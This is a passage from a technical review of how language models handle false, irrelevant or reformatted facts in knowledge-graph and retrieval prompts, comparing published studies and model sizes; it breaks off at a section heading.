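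When a triple in the graph contradicts what the model learned in training, nothing in the prompt shows which is right. Developers add a graph partly to correct outdated knowledge, so they want the model to accept triples that do this. But a model that readily accepts corrections will also tend to accept false triples. A test should include both kinds, because a model that ignored the graph would get a perfect score if every triple were false.

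### More correct answers to lose

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly without a graph, so contradictory triples put more correct answers at risk. But its extra knowledge also gives it more grounds to reject a false triple. Let *B* be the model's score without a graph and *r* the share of those correct answers that it keeps when the prompt contradicts them. Ignoring lucky guesses, the score with false triples is *B* × *r*, a loss of *B* × (1 − *r*).

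Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly without a graph, and a large one answers 60. Given a graph with false triples, the small model keeps 20% of its correct answers and the large one keeps 40%. The large model still gets more questions right (24 versus 6), but it also loses more correct answers (36 versus 24). To lose no more than the small model, it would have to keep at least 60% of its correct answers.

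The absolute drop gives the opposite ranking. If both models score 90 with correct triples, the large one drops by 66 points and the small one by 84. Whether false facts affect the larger model more can depend on whether the baseline is the undamaged graph or no graph.

### ClashEval: false facts in documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested conflicts in both directions, using six models and about 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from parametric knowledge (its "prior" answer) and then with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one.

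They define two kinds of error. Prior bias is the probability of a wrong reply when the document is right and the model's prior answer was wrong. Context bias is the probability of a wrong reply when the document is wrong and the prior answer was right. In their results, they count a reply as biased only if it repeats the wrong source, and list other wrong replies separately.

The table covers the second case, where the model had the right answer and the document contradicted it. The last two columns are estimates that combine these shares with each model's closed-book score.

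| Model | Closed-book score | Kept its answer | Followed the document | Gave a third answer | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Correct answers left per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 46% | 59% | 31% | 10% | 19 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 44% | 40% | 16% | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 39% | 49% | 12% | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 33% | 61% | 7% | 31 | 15 |
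| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 63% | 14% | 26 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 21% | 53% | 26% | 18 | 5 |

The estimates are rough because most questions had ten altered versions but those about names and places had only three. Even so, they show both effects of knowing more. GPT-4o kept a larger share of its correct answers than GPT-3.5 but lost a larger number, because it had more to begin with. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet lost about the same number, but Opus had almost twice as many correct answers left. Anthropic has not published their sizes, but Opus was more expensive and presumably larger.

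How a model resolves a conflict depends on more than what it knows. GPT-4o and Claude Opus knew almost equally many answers, but GPT-4o followed the false document about twice as often. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI and Anthropic trained them.

Wu and colleagues also report context bias as 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are half those in the table, which suggests that their denominator is all conflicts, including those where the document was right. Studies that quote ClashEval need to give the definition that matches the figure. Under the table's definition, prior bias was between 4% and 7% for all six models, so the models were much more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one.

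Plausible errors did more harm than implausible ones. GPT-4o, asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, answered Kharkiv without a document, though the correct answer is Simferopol. It adopted the altered answer when the document named Sevastopol, another Crimean city, but when the document named "Simpsonsopolis", it rejected that name and answered Simferopol. For every 10-point rise in the probability that a model assigned to its prior answer, it also became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to prefer the document, depending on the subject.

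Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between the model's answers with and without the document. Their program ranks the model's confidence in each answer against other answers of the same kind, then keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy across both kinds of conflict from 61.5% to 75.4%. It also made the model reject more correct documents, raising prior bias from 2.1% to 8.5% by the second definition. A system that uses a knowledge graph could apply the same check if the developer can see the model's probabilities.

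### Contradicting each model's own graph

An earlier study avoided the problem that models know different amounts. *"Merge Conflicts!" Exploring the Impacts of External Distractors to Parametric Knowledge Graphs* (Qian, Zhao and Wu, 2023) extracted a separate graph from each model's parametric knowledge. A program started with an entity such as Canada, asked the model for the country's capital, then asked for that city's mayor, and so on. It kept only the answers that the model repeated when asked again. The graphs therefore record what each model tends to answer, true or not.

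Qian and colleagues then added a statement that conflicted with one of these facts or altered it indirectly, and asked two to four linked questions, one at a time. They call these statements distractors, a term used elsewhere for true but irrelevant facts, although many of theirs are false. They measure consistency, the share of question chains in which the final answer still matches the model's own graph.

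GPT-3.5 was more consistent than MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the statement directly contradicted an answer, for example by naming Beijing as the capital of the United States, GPT-3.5 kept its final answer in 43% of chains and MPT-7B in 36%. When the statement was about a different subject, the figures rose to 68% and 54%. The two models differ in far more than size, so the gap is only weak evidence that larger models resist false facts better.

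Absurd statements, such as one naming an elephant as the capital, did only slightly less damage than believable ones. GPT-3.5's consistency was 58.5% with absurd statements and 55.9% with believable ones. But GPT-3.5 stopped answering, rather than giving a different final answer, in 68% of the chains disrupted by absurd statements and 40% of those disrupted by believable ones. MPT-7B stopped answering in less than a tenth of disrupted chains with either kind of statement.

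A false fact can also affect later steps of a reasoning path. In one example, after reading that London is the capital of China, a model answered a later question with The Shard, a London skyscraper, instead of China Zun in Beijing. But *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that when a question required several steps at once, models often ignored the new premise and answered from parametric knowledge alone.

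The two findings are compatible because Qian and colleagues asked about each step separately and kept the model's earlier replies in the conversation. Suppose a model is asked where the architect of the Gehry Tower was born, and the prompt contains a false triple naming Zaha Hadid as the architect but doesn't give her birthplace. A model that combines the triple with its own knowledge will answer "Baghdad", while one that ignores the triple will correctly answer "Toronto", so a false fact in the middle of a path may not affect the score.

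### Altered graphs and two versions of GPT-4.1

Dell'Oro's master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Politecnico di Milano, academic year 2025–2026), adapted ClashEval to knowledge graphs. He took 1,462 questions from WebQSP and replaced every correct answer in each question's subgraph, so that no triple still gave the correct answer. He made four versions of these replacements. The slight version might change Toronto to Montreal, the significant version used a more distant replacement, the comical version used a joke name, and the incomprehensible version usually used a meaningless string of eight characters.

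Dell'Oro tested three ways of finding facts. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a specially trained model proposes a sequence of relations, such as architect and then place of birth, and a program retrieves the triples that fit. In Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR), a trained model can write only paths that exist in the graph. Both methods pass their paths to GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which writes the final answer. In Think-on-Graph (ToG), GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-nano itself explores the graph.

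A reply is adherent if it matches the altered answer, resistant if it matches the original one, and incorrect otherwise. Dell'Oro counts correct replies for the unaltered graph as adherent. The table shows the percentages for GCR and RoG.

| Method and graph | Nano adherent | Nano resistant | Nano incorrect | GPT-4.1 adherent | GPT-4.1 resistant | GPT-4.1 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
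| GCR, unaltered | 87 | – | 13 | 88 | – | 12 |
| GCR, slight | 64 | 10 | 26 | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| GCR, significant | 52 | 11 | 37 | 57 | 8 | 35 |
| GCR, comical | 63 | 10 | 27 | 62 | 14 | 24 |
| GCR, incomprehensible | 24 | 21 | 55 | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| RoG, unaltered | 80 | – | 20 | 91 | – | 9 |
| RoG, slight | 50 | 21 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| RoG, significant | 39 | 20 | 41 | 40 | 31 | 29 |
| RoG, comical | 42 | 25 | 33 | 42 | 30 | 28 |
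| RoG, incomprehensible | 7 | 35 | 58 | 14 | 57 | 29 |

For the first three kinds of alteration, the two models followed the false answer about equally often. Because of the cost, Dell'Oro ran GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions, so most of its percentages are uncertain by about 10 points either way. The nano results cover the full set, and the 86 questions could be easier or harder than that set.

The models differ more clearly with the meaningless strings. GPT-4.1 copied the string more often than nano in GCR and gave the true answer more often in RoG. With both methods, it gave fewer answers that were neither the string nor the true answer. The larger model thus seems better at producing one of these two answers, but which one it produces depends on the method.

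The four alterations do not form a steady scale. Both models followed joke names at least as often as significant replacements, perhaps because a joke name still resembles the original. The labels may also be unreliable for the 500 questions whose expected answer is a place, because the instruction that the thesis prints for altering places is the one for people and asks for a first and last name.

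Only the resistant replies help a user who wants the truth. The next table covers slight alterations and compares these replies with the scores for the unaltered graph and for the question alone.

| Method | Model | Unaltered graph | No graph | True answer despite altered graph | Drop from unaltered graph | Drop from no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | GPT-4.1-nano | 87% | 58% | 10% | 77 | 48 |
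| GCR | GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 13% | 75 | 63 |
| RoG | GPT-4.1-nano | 80% | 58% | 21% | 59 | 37 |
| RoG | GPT-4.1 | 91% | 76% | 30% | 61 | 46 |

The two models lose almost the same amount relative to their scores with the unaltered graph. Relative to their closed-book scores, with no graph, GPT-4.1 loses more because it could answer more of the questions by itself. These closed-book scores are probably too low. Dell'Oro checked 100 replies marked wrong and found that 44 were acceptable and had been marked wrong because of the answer key. For example, the model answered "Patois" where the key listed Jamaican English and Jamaican Creole English.

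He also calculated context bias, using only questions that the model had answered correctly without a graph and for which the method had found a usable path. With slight alterations, context bias in GCR was 72% for both models, while in RoG it was 57% for nano and 53% for GPT-4.1. With significant alterations in GCR, GPT-4.1 followed the false answer more often than nano did, in 76% of cases compared with 59%, a larger gap than sampling error is likely to explain.

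Dell'Oro compares these figures with ClashEval but gives GPT-4o's context bias there as 31.3%, which is Claude Opus's figure. GPT-4o's is 60.8%. Excluding the meaningless strings, context bias in RoG is therefore lower than GPT-4o's in ClashEval, whereas the thesis states that it is higher.

The method affected adherence more than the model did. GCR raised adherence by about 15 points on average compared with RoG, while using GPT-4.1 instead of nano raised it by 4. ToG found no path for about three-quarters of the questions with nano and half with GPT-4.1. When it found a path in an altered graph, the models gave the altered answer in at most 7% of cases.

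The instructions may explain part of the difference. The prompts for GCR and RoG tell the model to answer only from the paths and warn that the answer may seem wrong, while ToG's prompt also lets it use its own knowledge. But ToG also did badly with the unaltered graph, so its low adherence cannot be due entirely to the model sensibly rejecting false facts.

### When the graph itself comes from false documents

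*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of false facts in graphs that a language model extracted from documents. The questions come from RGB, a dataset that pairs them with documents containing factual errors. The graphs come from GraphRAG, a system that extracts entities and relations and summarises groups of them. The paper compares the original documents with four versions of the graph prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

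| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 93 | 96 |
| False documents as text | 9 | 71 |
| Graph with the benchmark's prompt | 1 | 11 |
| Graph with GraphRAG's default prompt | 7 | 8 |
| Graph with a prompt to use only external facts | 3 | 0 |
| Graph with a prompt to use the model's knowledge too | 24 | 35 |

Both models knew nearly all the answers, so the 62-point gap between them when given false documents must come from how they handled the conflict. The gap is little evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI presented GPT-4o-mini as a small model and it may have fewer parameters than GPT-3.5.

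Turning the documents into a graph halved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, even with the best graph prompt. The extraction may have removed wording that would have helped the model spot the errors. When told to rely only on the graph, the model got no answers right, as expected if it follows that instruction and the graph is false.

The study's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with its other measures. With the last prompt in the table, GPT-4o-mini detected an error every time and corrected 86% of the errors it detected, yet only 35% of its answers counted as correct. Amamou and colleagues may have calculated accuracy from different replies or by a different rule, so the low graph scores warrant some caution.

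Sui and colleagues report a more favourable result for questions that need a paragraph-long answer. Triples still reduced unsupported statements when part of the graph was contaminated. The damage was also milder, because many of the altered triples had no bearing on the question, whereas Dell'Oro made the answer itself false every time.

Triples from the undamaged graph helped stronger and weaker models by about the same amount. Sui and colleagues split each reply into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Triples raised the share of supported claims from 55% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 58% for Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. The other three models gained between 16 and 18 points. The stronger models therefore did not have a larger benefit to lose, though they might lose it at a different rate.

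### Plausibility and wording

Published estimates of how often models follow false context vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time with a later one in which they followed the context 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the later one supplied fluent text written to support the false answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also notes that coherent evidence strongly affects which source a model follows.

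A false triple may be easier for a model to reject than a detailed passage because it states a claim without supporting detail. Qian and colleagues found a similar but small effect when they expanded a false sentence into a paragraph, which lowered consistency by about 3 points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for MPT-7B. Systems that rewrite triples as fluent text could therefore make errors slightly more persuasive.

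Newer models remain vulnerable to plausible errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. A plausible contradiction in the prompt cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models returned to their own knowledge more readily when the contradiction was less plausible. An attacker can plant plausible false triples about exactly the facts users ask for, so tests with random errors, such as the one by Dai and colleagues, may understate the risk of deliberate tampering.

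### Do larger models follow false facts more?

The comparisons gave mixed results. Claude Opus followed false documents less often than Claude Sonnet, while GPT-4.1 followed altered graphs about as often as GPT-4.1-nano, and more often in one setting. The parameter counts of these models are not public.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested open models of known size, including several from the same families. Their triples concern local Czech and Slovak facts, which models are less likely to know. They made a counterfactual version by replacing entities with others of the same type, and a fictional version by replacing them with invented ones. The models first had to classify each set of triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional. In a separate task, they had to express the triples as sentences in four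 languages.

Another language model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences reproduced the triples. The table shows the two model families with more than one size. About 36% of the inputs were factual.

| Model | Classified correctly | Labelled factual | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36.2% | 94% | 4.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.5% | 92% | 4.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.8% | 55% | 4.94 |
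| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.3% | 53% | 4.84 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 52.0% | 40% | 4.90 |

The larger models in both families were better at recognising false triples, while the two small Gemma models accepted almost everything. But the larger models also reproduced their input more faithfully. Across all nine models, the counterfactual versions lowered faithfulness by 0.07 points in the small group, 0.05 in the medium group and 0.02 in the large group. The two large models scored 4.92 for faithfulness on inputs they tended to label counterfactual and 4.94 on those they tended to label factual, so recognising a false triple hardly affected whether they repeated it.

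Repeating the input was correct here because the task was to express the triples, not check them. A model might use its knowledge differently if someone asked where Gehry was born and wanted the true answer. The small differences also depend on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with human ratings, the overall effect of counterfactual triples was 0.18 points instead of 0.05.

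Models sometimes corrected the input without being asked. When a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Such corrections were too rare to protect users from a bad graph. A large model could make more use of its knowledge if it checked the triples in a separate step before answering. But on these local facts, even the best classifier, gpt-oss-120b, was right only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

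## Irrelevant facts: true triples that do not help

The triple (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry) is true, so accepting it does no harm, but a model might use it, or another true fact about the building, to answer a question about Gehry's birthplace. If a test adds such distractor facts and keeps the reasoning path in the prompt, the model still has all the facts it needs and no false ones, so any drop in accuracy must come from the added facts.

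### Adding neighbours to the reasoning path

Dai and colleagues ran this test on the same three models as their damage test. They started with the reasoning path alone and added neighbouring facts until about 86% of the entities were outside the path. The table shows percentage scores for linearized triples.

| Questions | Model | Path alone | 50% of entities off the path | 86% off the path | Change from path alone to 86% |
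|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | ChatGPT | 50.80 | 51.71 | 50.60 | −0.20 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 13B | 46.62 | 42.43 | 42.98 | −3.64 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 7B | 36.76 | 35.95 | 32.84 | −3.92 |
| KQAPro | ChatGPT | 49.33 | 52.54 | 54.03 | +4.70 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 13B | 36.69 | 31.60 | 32.75 | −3.94 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 7B | 23.10 | 25.64 | 27.63 | +4.53 |

On LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT's score hardly changed and both Vicunas lost almost 4 points. Each change has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the Vicunas' losses are probably real, but the gap between them and ChatGPT could be due to chance. On KQAPro, the largest and smallest models improved and the middle one got worse. Those differences are too large to be due to chance, and they don't consistently rise or fall with model size.

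These results fit poorly with the claim that larger models are less robust. Expanding the path to the largest subgraph, where the damage test starts, lowered ChatGPT's score on LC-QuAD 2.0 by 0.2 points. Replacing 90% of the entities then lowered it by another 33 points. The heavily damaged prompts also consisted largely of irrelevant facts, but irrelevant facts alone had barely lowered the score. The large losses probably came from losing the path, with some contribution from false triples.

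It is unclear why two models improved on KQAPro. Dai and colleagues suggest that models can find useful knowledge in the background facts, but that doesn't explain why Vicuna 13B got worse on the same prompts. The format also matters, since when the facts were written as sentences, ChatGPT's KQAPro score fell as the subgraph grew.

The distance of the added facts had little effect on scores. When Dai and colleagues added the same number of entities either one step away or spread over two steps, scores on the two large question sets differed by less than 2 points. Vicuna 7B did slightly worse with the more distant facts on both sets and the other two models did slightly better, but differences this small could be due to chance.

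Even the largest of these subgraphs has only about 20 triples for a two-step question. Some current systems put ten times as many in a prompt.

### Neighbours without the path

In the path-removal test, all three models still scored higher than without a graph. The last column below shows how much of the undamaged graph's benefit remained, assuming the removal started from the largest subgraph.

| Questions | Model | No graph | Path removed | Undamaged | Share of benefit kept |
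|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | ChatGPT | 16.42 | 27.51 | 50.60 | 32% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 13B | 13.47 | 23.17 | 42.98 | 33% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 7B | 2.60 | 18.37 | 32.84 | 52% |
| KQAPro | ChatGPT | 15.77 | 30.09 | 54.03 | 37% |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 13B | 10.29 | 22.18 | 32.75 | 53% |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 7B | 3.55 | 18.82 | 27.63 | 63% |

Facts that don't answer the question thus seem to provide between a third and two-thirds of the graph's benefit. Dai and colleagues propose that the triples "stimulate LLM thinking with question-related information", so that the model outputs an answer it had already learned. There are at least two simpler explanations.

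One explanation is that the answer was still in the prompt, as it was for the manga question. ChatGPT answered "Illustration, storytelling, comic art" without a graph and "mangaka" with the remaining triples. The model only had to copy the word, though Dai and colleagues describe this as drawing an analogy from similar knowledge.

The triples may also show the model what kind of answer to give. Several triples in the manga prompt pair a person with an occupation, which suggests that the answer should be a job title and not a list of activities. This would also help a model that knows the answer but would otherwise word it differently from Wikidata, because the scoring compares text.

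A second published example is a question about whether David Koresh's given name was David or Wayne. ChatGPT's reply changed from "False" to "True", the expected answer, when triples were added to the prompt. These gave the first names of David Bowie, Dave Arneson and Wayne Shorter but not Koresh's, so the model had no answer to copy. They may have helped it interpret an oddly worded question, but one changed reply to a true-or-false question is weak evidence.

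If stimulated recall were the main cause, models with more parametric knowledge should gain more. But the smallest model, Vicuna 7B, gained the most on all three question sets, including 39 points on QALD-7, where ChatGPT gained 8. That fits better with the suspicion that Vicuna 7B's closed-book score was too low. Recall could account for part of ChatGPT's gains of 11 points on LC-QuAD 2.0 and 14 on KQAPro.

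Two tests could distinguish between the explanations. One would delete every triple that names the answer. The other would use triples from an unrelated question with the same kind of answer, which would show the model the right form without giving it related facts.

An earlier result from Baek and colleagues is evidence against the recall explanation. When the triples selected for a question did not contain an answer, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did worse than it did with no triples. Their scoring accepted any reply that mentioned a correct answer, so showing the model the right form for an answer would have helped little. However, they chose the triples closest in meaning to each question, and these may mislead the model more than random neighbours would.

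### Random triples and older models

Baek and colleagues also compared prompts without triples to prompts with ten random triples about the entities in the question. They tested 11 models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The questions came from two versions of WebQSP and from Mintaka, a set of complex questions built on Wikidata. The table shows how many points the random triples added or removed in the four model families tested at more than one size.

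| Model | Parameters | WebQSP (Freebase) | WebQSP (Wikidata) | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.8 billion | +14.6 | +7.6 | +6.4 |
| T5 | 3 billion | +5.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| T5 | 11 billion | +8.1 | +9.1 | +1.8 |
| OPT | 2.7 billion | +8.2 | +13.3 | +8.4 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| OPT | 13 billion | +4.9 | +5.9 | +1.5 |
| T0 | 3 billion | +11.2 | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| T0 | 11 billion | +10.4 | +3.5 | +2.4 |
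| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | +6.4 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | +2.3 | −7.0 | −4.8 |

The results for the two sizes of GPT-3 fit the claim that irrelevant facts hurt larger models more. The larger one gained less or lost more on every question set, and its losses of 7.0 and 4.8 points are much larger than chance would explain. The other families show no consistent trend with size. AlexaTM, the second-largest model tested with 20 billion parameters, gained between 4 and 13 points.

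The GPT-3 result doesn't show that the larger model was easier to distract, because random triples are not always irrelevant. The ten triples contained an answer for 25% of the Freebase questions, 23% of the WebQSP questions on Wikidata and 11% of the Mintaka questions. Such a triple helps only if the model doesn't already know the answer. On the Wikidata version of WebQSP, the larger GPT-3 answered 68% of the questions correctly without triples and the smaller one 49%. The larger model therefore had fewer wrong answers for the triples to correct and more right answers for them to disrupt, so it could do worse overall even if irrelevant triples misled both models equally often.

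With random triples, the larger GPT-3 also scored highest of all 11 models on every question set. The better remedy for its users was to choose the triples more carefully, because with the ten triples closest in meaning to the question, it scored higher than without a graph on all three sets, by 10.3, 2.0 and 0.5 points.

Baek and colleagues found that most models did best with five or ten selected triples, and that the accuracy of the OPT models fell sharply with 15 or 30. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so these limits mostly don't apply to them.

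### How many triples newer models can use

*Simple Is Effective* (2024) introduced SubgraphRAG, which retrieves a subgraph and gives it to a language model without fine-tuning the model. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* varied the number of triples SubgraphRAG retrieves. Models that handle long prompts well kept improving as the number grew, despite the additional irrelevant facts, while smaller models stopped improving earlier. With 200 triples, SubgraphRAG was the most accurate trainable retrieval system in that comparison.

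This is nearly the reverse of the GPT-3 result, but the two tests measure different things. A longer list from SubgraphRAG contains more distractors but also more of the facts needed to answer the question. If a model stops improving as the list grows, it may be unable to find the new useful facts, or the distractors may cancel out their benefit. Either way, the best number of triples for a large model may not suit a small one.

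Larger models don't always benefit from more facts. *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) raised its retrieval settings from three entities and five relations to five entities and seven relations. Larger models gained only marginally on CWQ, which the paper interprets as a sign of noise in the bigger subgraphs. It is also possible that the smaller subgraphs already contained most of the facts needed to answer the questions.

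*SKA-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models understand tables and graphs, separates the type of noise from its amount by keeping the prompt at about 4,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) and changing which irrelevant triples fill it. "Hard" noise lies less than two steps away in the graph, and "easy" noise lies at least four steps away. Performance varied with the difficulty of the noise, and stronger models were more robust. Stronger models are not always larger, but the result does not support the idea that better models are easier to distract.

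Comparisons of subgraph sizes can mislead if the questions differ. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with the reasoning path alone, with 25 triples and with 50. On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, the scores were 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. Without that restriction, the score seemed to fall from 0.737 to 0.649, but the questions in the 25-triple condition were easier, averaging 1.49 steps compared with 2.11 for the path alone.

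With only 77 questions, the 95% intervals run from about 0.63 to 0.82, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also pools the models, so it doesn't show whether model size mattered. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal questions by excluding questions whose path they could not expand to two steps.

### Distractors in text

Few knowledge-graph tests compare several sizes of a recent model family. The tests below use irrelevant text instead, so their results may not apply to lists of triples.

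Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, added distractions to school maths problems and tested 13 models. In one test, unrelated documents such as Wikipedia pages and financial reports filled up to 90% of the context window, the maximum length of text that a model can process. In another, the model being tested first rewrote the problem to add harmless details, for example that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. These details resemble distractor facts from a subgraph more closely than the unrelated documents do. The table shows the loss in points for the open model families with more than one size, treating Mistral and Mixtral as one family.

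| Model | Loss with unrelated documents | Loss with harmless details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.6 | 17.9 |

Mixtral had the largest average loss over the study's four tests, but Gemma 2 27B lost more with unrelated documents. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model than Mixtral, lost less than Mixtral under every kind of distraction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mixtral showed the worst degradation, but wrongly called it the largest model tested.

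With harmless details, the larger Llama and Gemma models lost less and the larger Mistral model lost more. Each test used only 56 questions, so one question is worth 1.8 points and most of these differences could be chance. The test with unrelated documents is even less suited to comparing sizes, because the documents filled a share of each model's context window and models with longer windows therefore received more text. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable reply to any question in that test, often a sign that a model has begun repeating itself, so its 75-point loss measures a breakdown rather than a tendency to choose the wrong facts.

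Cao and colleagues tested 11 models with more realistic distractions, supplying between 5 and 100 documents that a search program had retrieved. They measured, among other things, whether an answer with more documents was at least as good as the answers with fewer. Every model scored above 75% on overall robustness. GPT-5 was usually the most robust on questions with short answers, but the cheaper GPT-5-mini beat it on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries.

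They also estimated how much perfect robustness would improve accuracy by keeping the best answer each model had given up to that point as the number of documents grew. This raised accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen3-4B, which brought the small model close to GPT-5. The smaller model seems to have lost more accuracy to unhelpful documents. Part of the gain is probably luck, though, because choosing the best of many attempts helps a model more when its answers vary more.

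### Reasoning models and training

Models trained to reason step by step before answering may be harder to distract. In the test with unrelated documents, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind, lost 2 of 56 answers, while GPT-4o lost 35. OpenAI has not published either model's size, and o1-preview may have done well because it was strong at maths. Cao and colleagues provide broader evidence. The Qwen and GPT models that became less robust without reasoning did so even on questions that a single document could answer.

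Irrelevant facts can mislead a model even when it shows its working. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated maths problems from graphs in which each entity is a quantity, such as the number of shops on a campus. They added 1 to 15 quantities that the solution did not need and wrote the problems out as sentences. The models saw five worked examples and had to write out each step. On problems with five steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less, so a test that checks only the answer can miss some of the faulty steps.

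Yang and colleagues propose that errors grow as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. With an exponent of 0.49, errors would almost quadruple between 1 and 15 distractors. The accuracies above show the error rate rising only from 57% to 81%, so the formula must describe another measure of error or fit poorly. The finding that distractors do more harm when a problem has more steps doesn't depend on the formula.

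In another experiment, they held model size constant and trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems with up to 15 steps, either without distractors or with many. Both versions solved about 82% of new problems of that length when there were no distractors. With distractors, the version trained without them solved 36% and the version trained with them solved 78%. This benefit carried over poorly to longer problems with distractors, where the two versions solved only 13% and 19%.

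## How the format of the graph changes the result

Dai and colleagues tested missing and false facts only in prompts that gave the graph as a plain list of triples. A program can also write the same facts as sentences or structured data. With an undamaged graph, the choice of format changed ChatGPT's score by more than 30 points, so it could also affect how much each model's score drops when facts are missing or false.

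### One subgraph in five formats

The table shows how the four facts about the Gehry Tower might look in each format.

| Format | The four facts |
|---|---|
| Shuffled triples | (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry), (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto), (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building), (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry) |
| Joined paths | Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto; Gehry Tower, instance of, office building; DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry |
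| Rule-made sentences | The architect of Gehry Tower is Frank Gehry. The place of birth of Frank Gehry is Toronto. Gehry Tower is an instance of office building. The architect of DZ Bank building is Frank Gehry. |
| Model-written prose | The Gehry Tower is an office building designed by the Toronto-born architect Frank Gehry, who also designed the DZ Bank building. |
| JSON | `{"Gehry Tower": {"architect": ["Frank Gehry"], "instance of": ["office building"]}, "Frank Gehry": {"place of birth": ["Toronto"]}, "DZ Bank building": {"architect": ["Frank Gehry"]}}` |

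Dai and colleagues tested the first four. Their joined paths, which they call meta paths, combine triples that share an entity. Fixed rules turned these paths into sentences, and MVP, a text-generating model from 2022, turned them into prose. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, groups everything recorded under one entity but separates the two buildings that Gehry designed.

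### The comparison with an undamaged graph

The next table shows percentage scores on LC-QuAD 2.0 with the largest subgraph. The last column repeats the result for a list of triples at 90% replacement.

| Model | No graph | Triples | Joined paths | Rule-made sentences | Model-written prose | Triples, 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16.42 | 50.60 | 47.23 | 21.80 | 17.94 | 17.64 |
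| Vicuna 13B | 13.47 | 42.98 | 36.20 | 18.03 | 15.14 | 17.51 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.60 | 32.84 | 28.53 | 10.80 | 8.92 | 11.98 |

When a model wrote out the undamaged graph as prose, ChatGPT scored only 1.5 points more than it did without a graph. It gained about as much from a list of triples with 90% of the entities replaced. The two Vicuna models did worse with the prose than with the damaged triples. On QALD-7, ChatGPT scored lower with the prose (63.96) than with no graph (71.45).

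When the format changed from triples to prose, ChatGPT's score fell by 32.7 points, Vicuna 13B's by 27.8 and Vicuna 7B's by 23.9. The point drops ranked the same way in the damage test, although changing the format didn't involve deliberately deleting or falsifying facts. As a share of the score with triples, the drop was 65% for ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B and 73% for Vicuna 7B. ChatGPT had the most points to lose in both tests because it started with the highest score.

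### Did the conversion lose facts?

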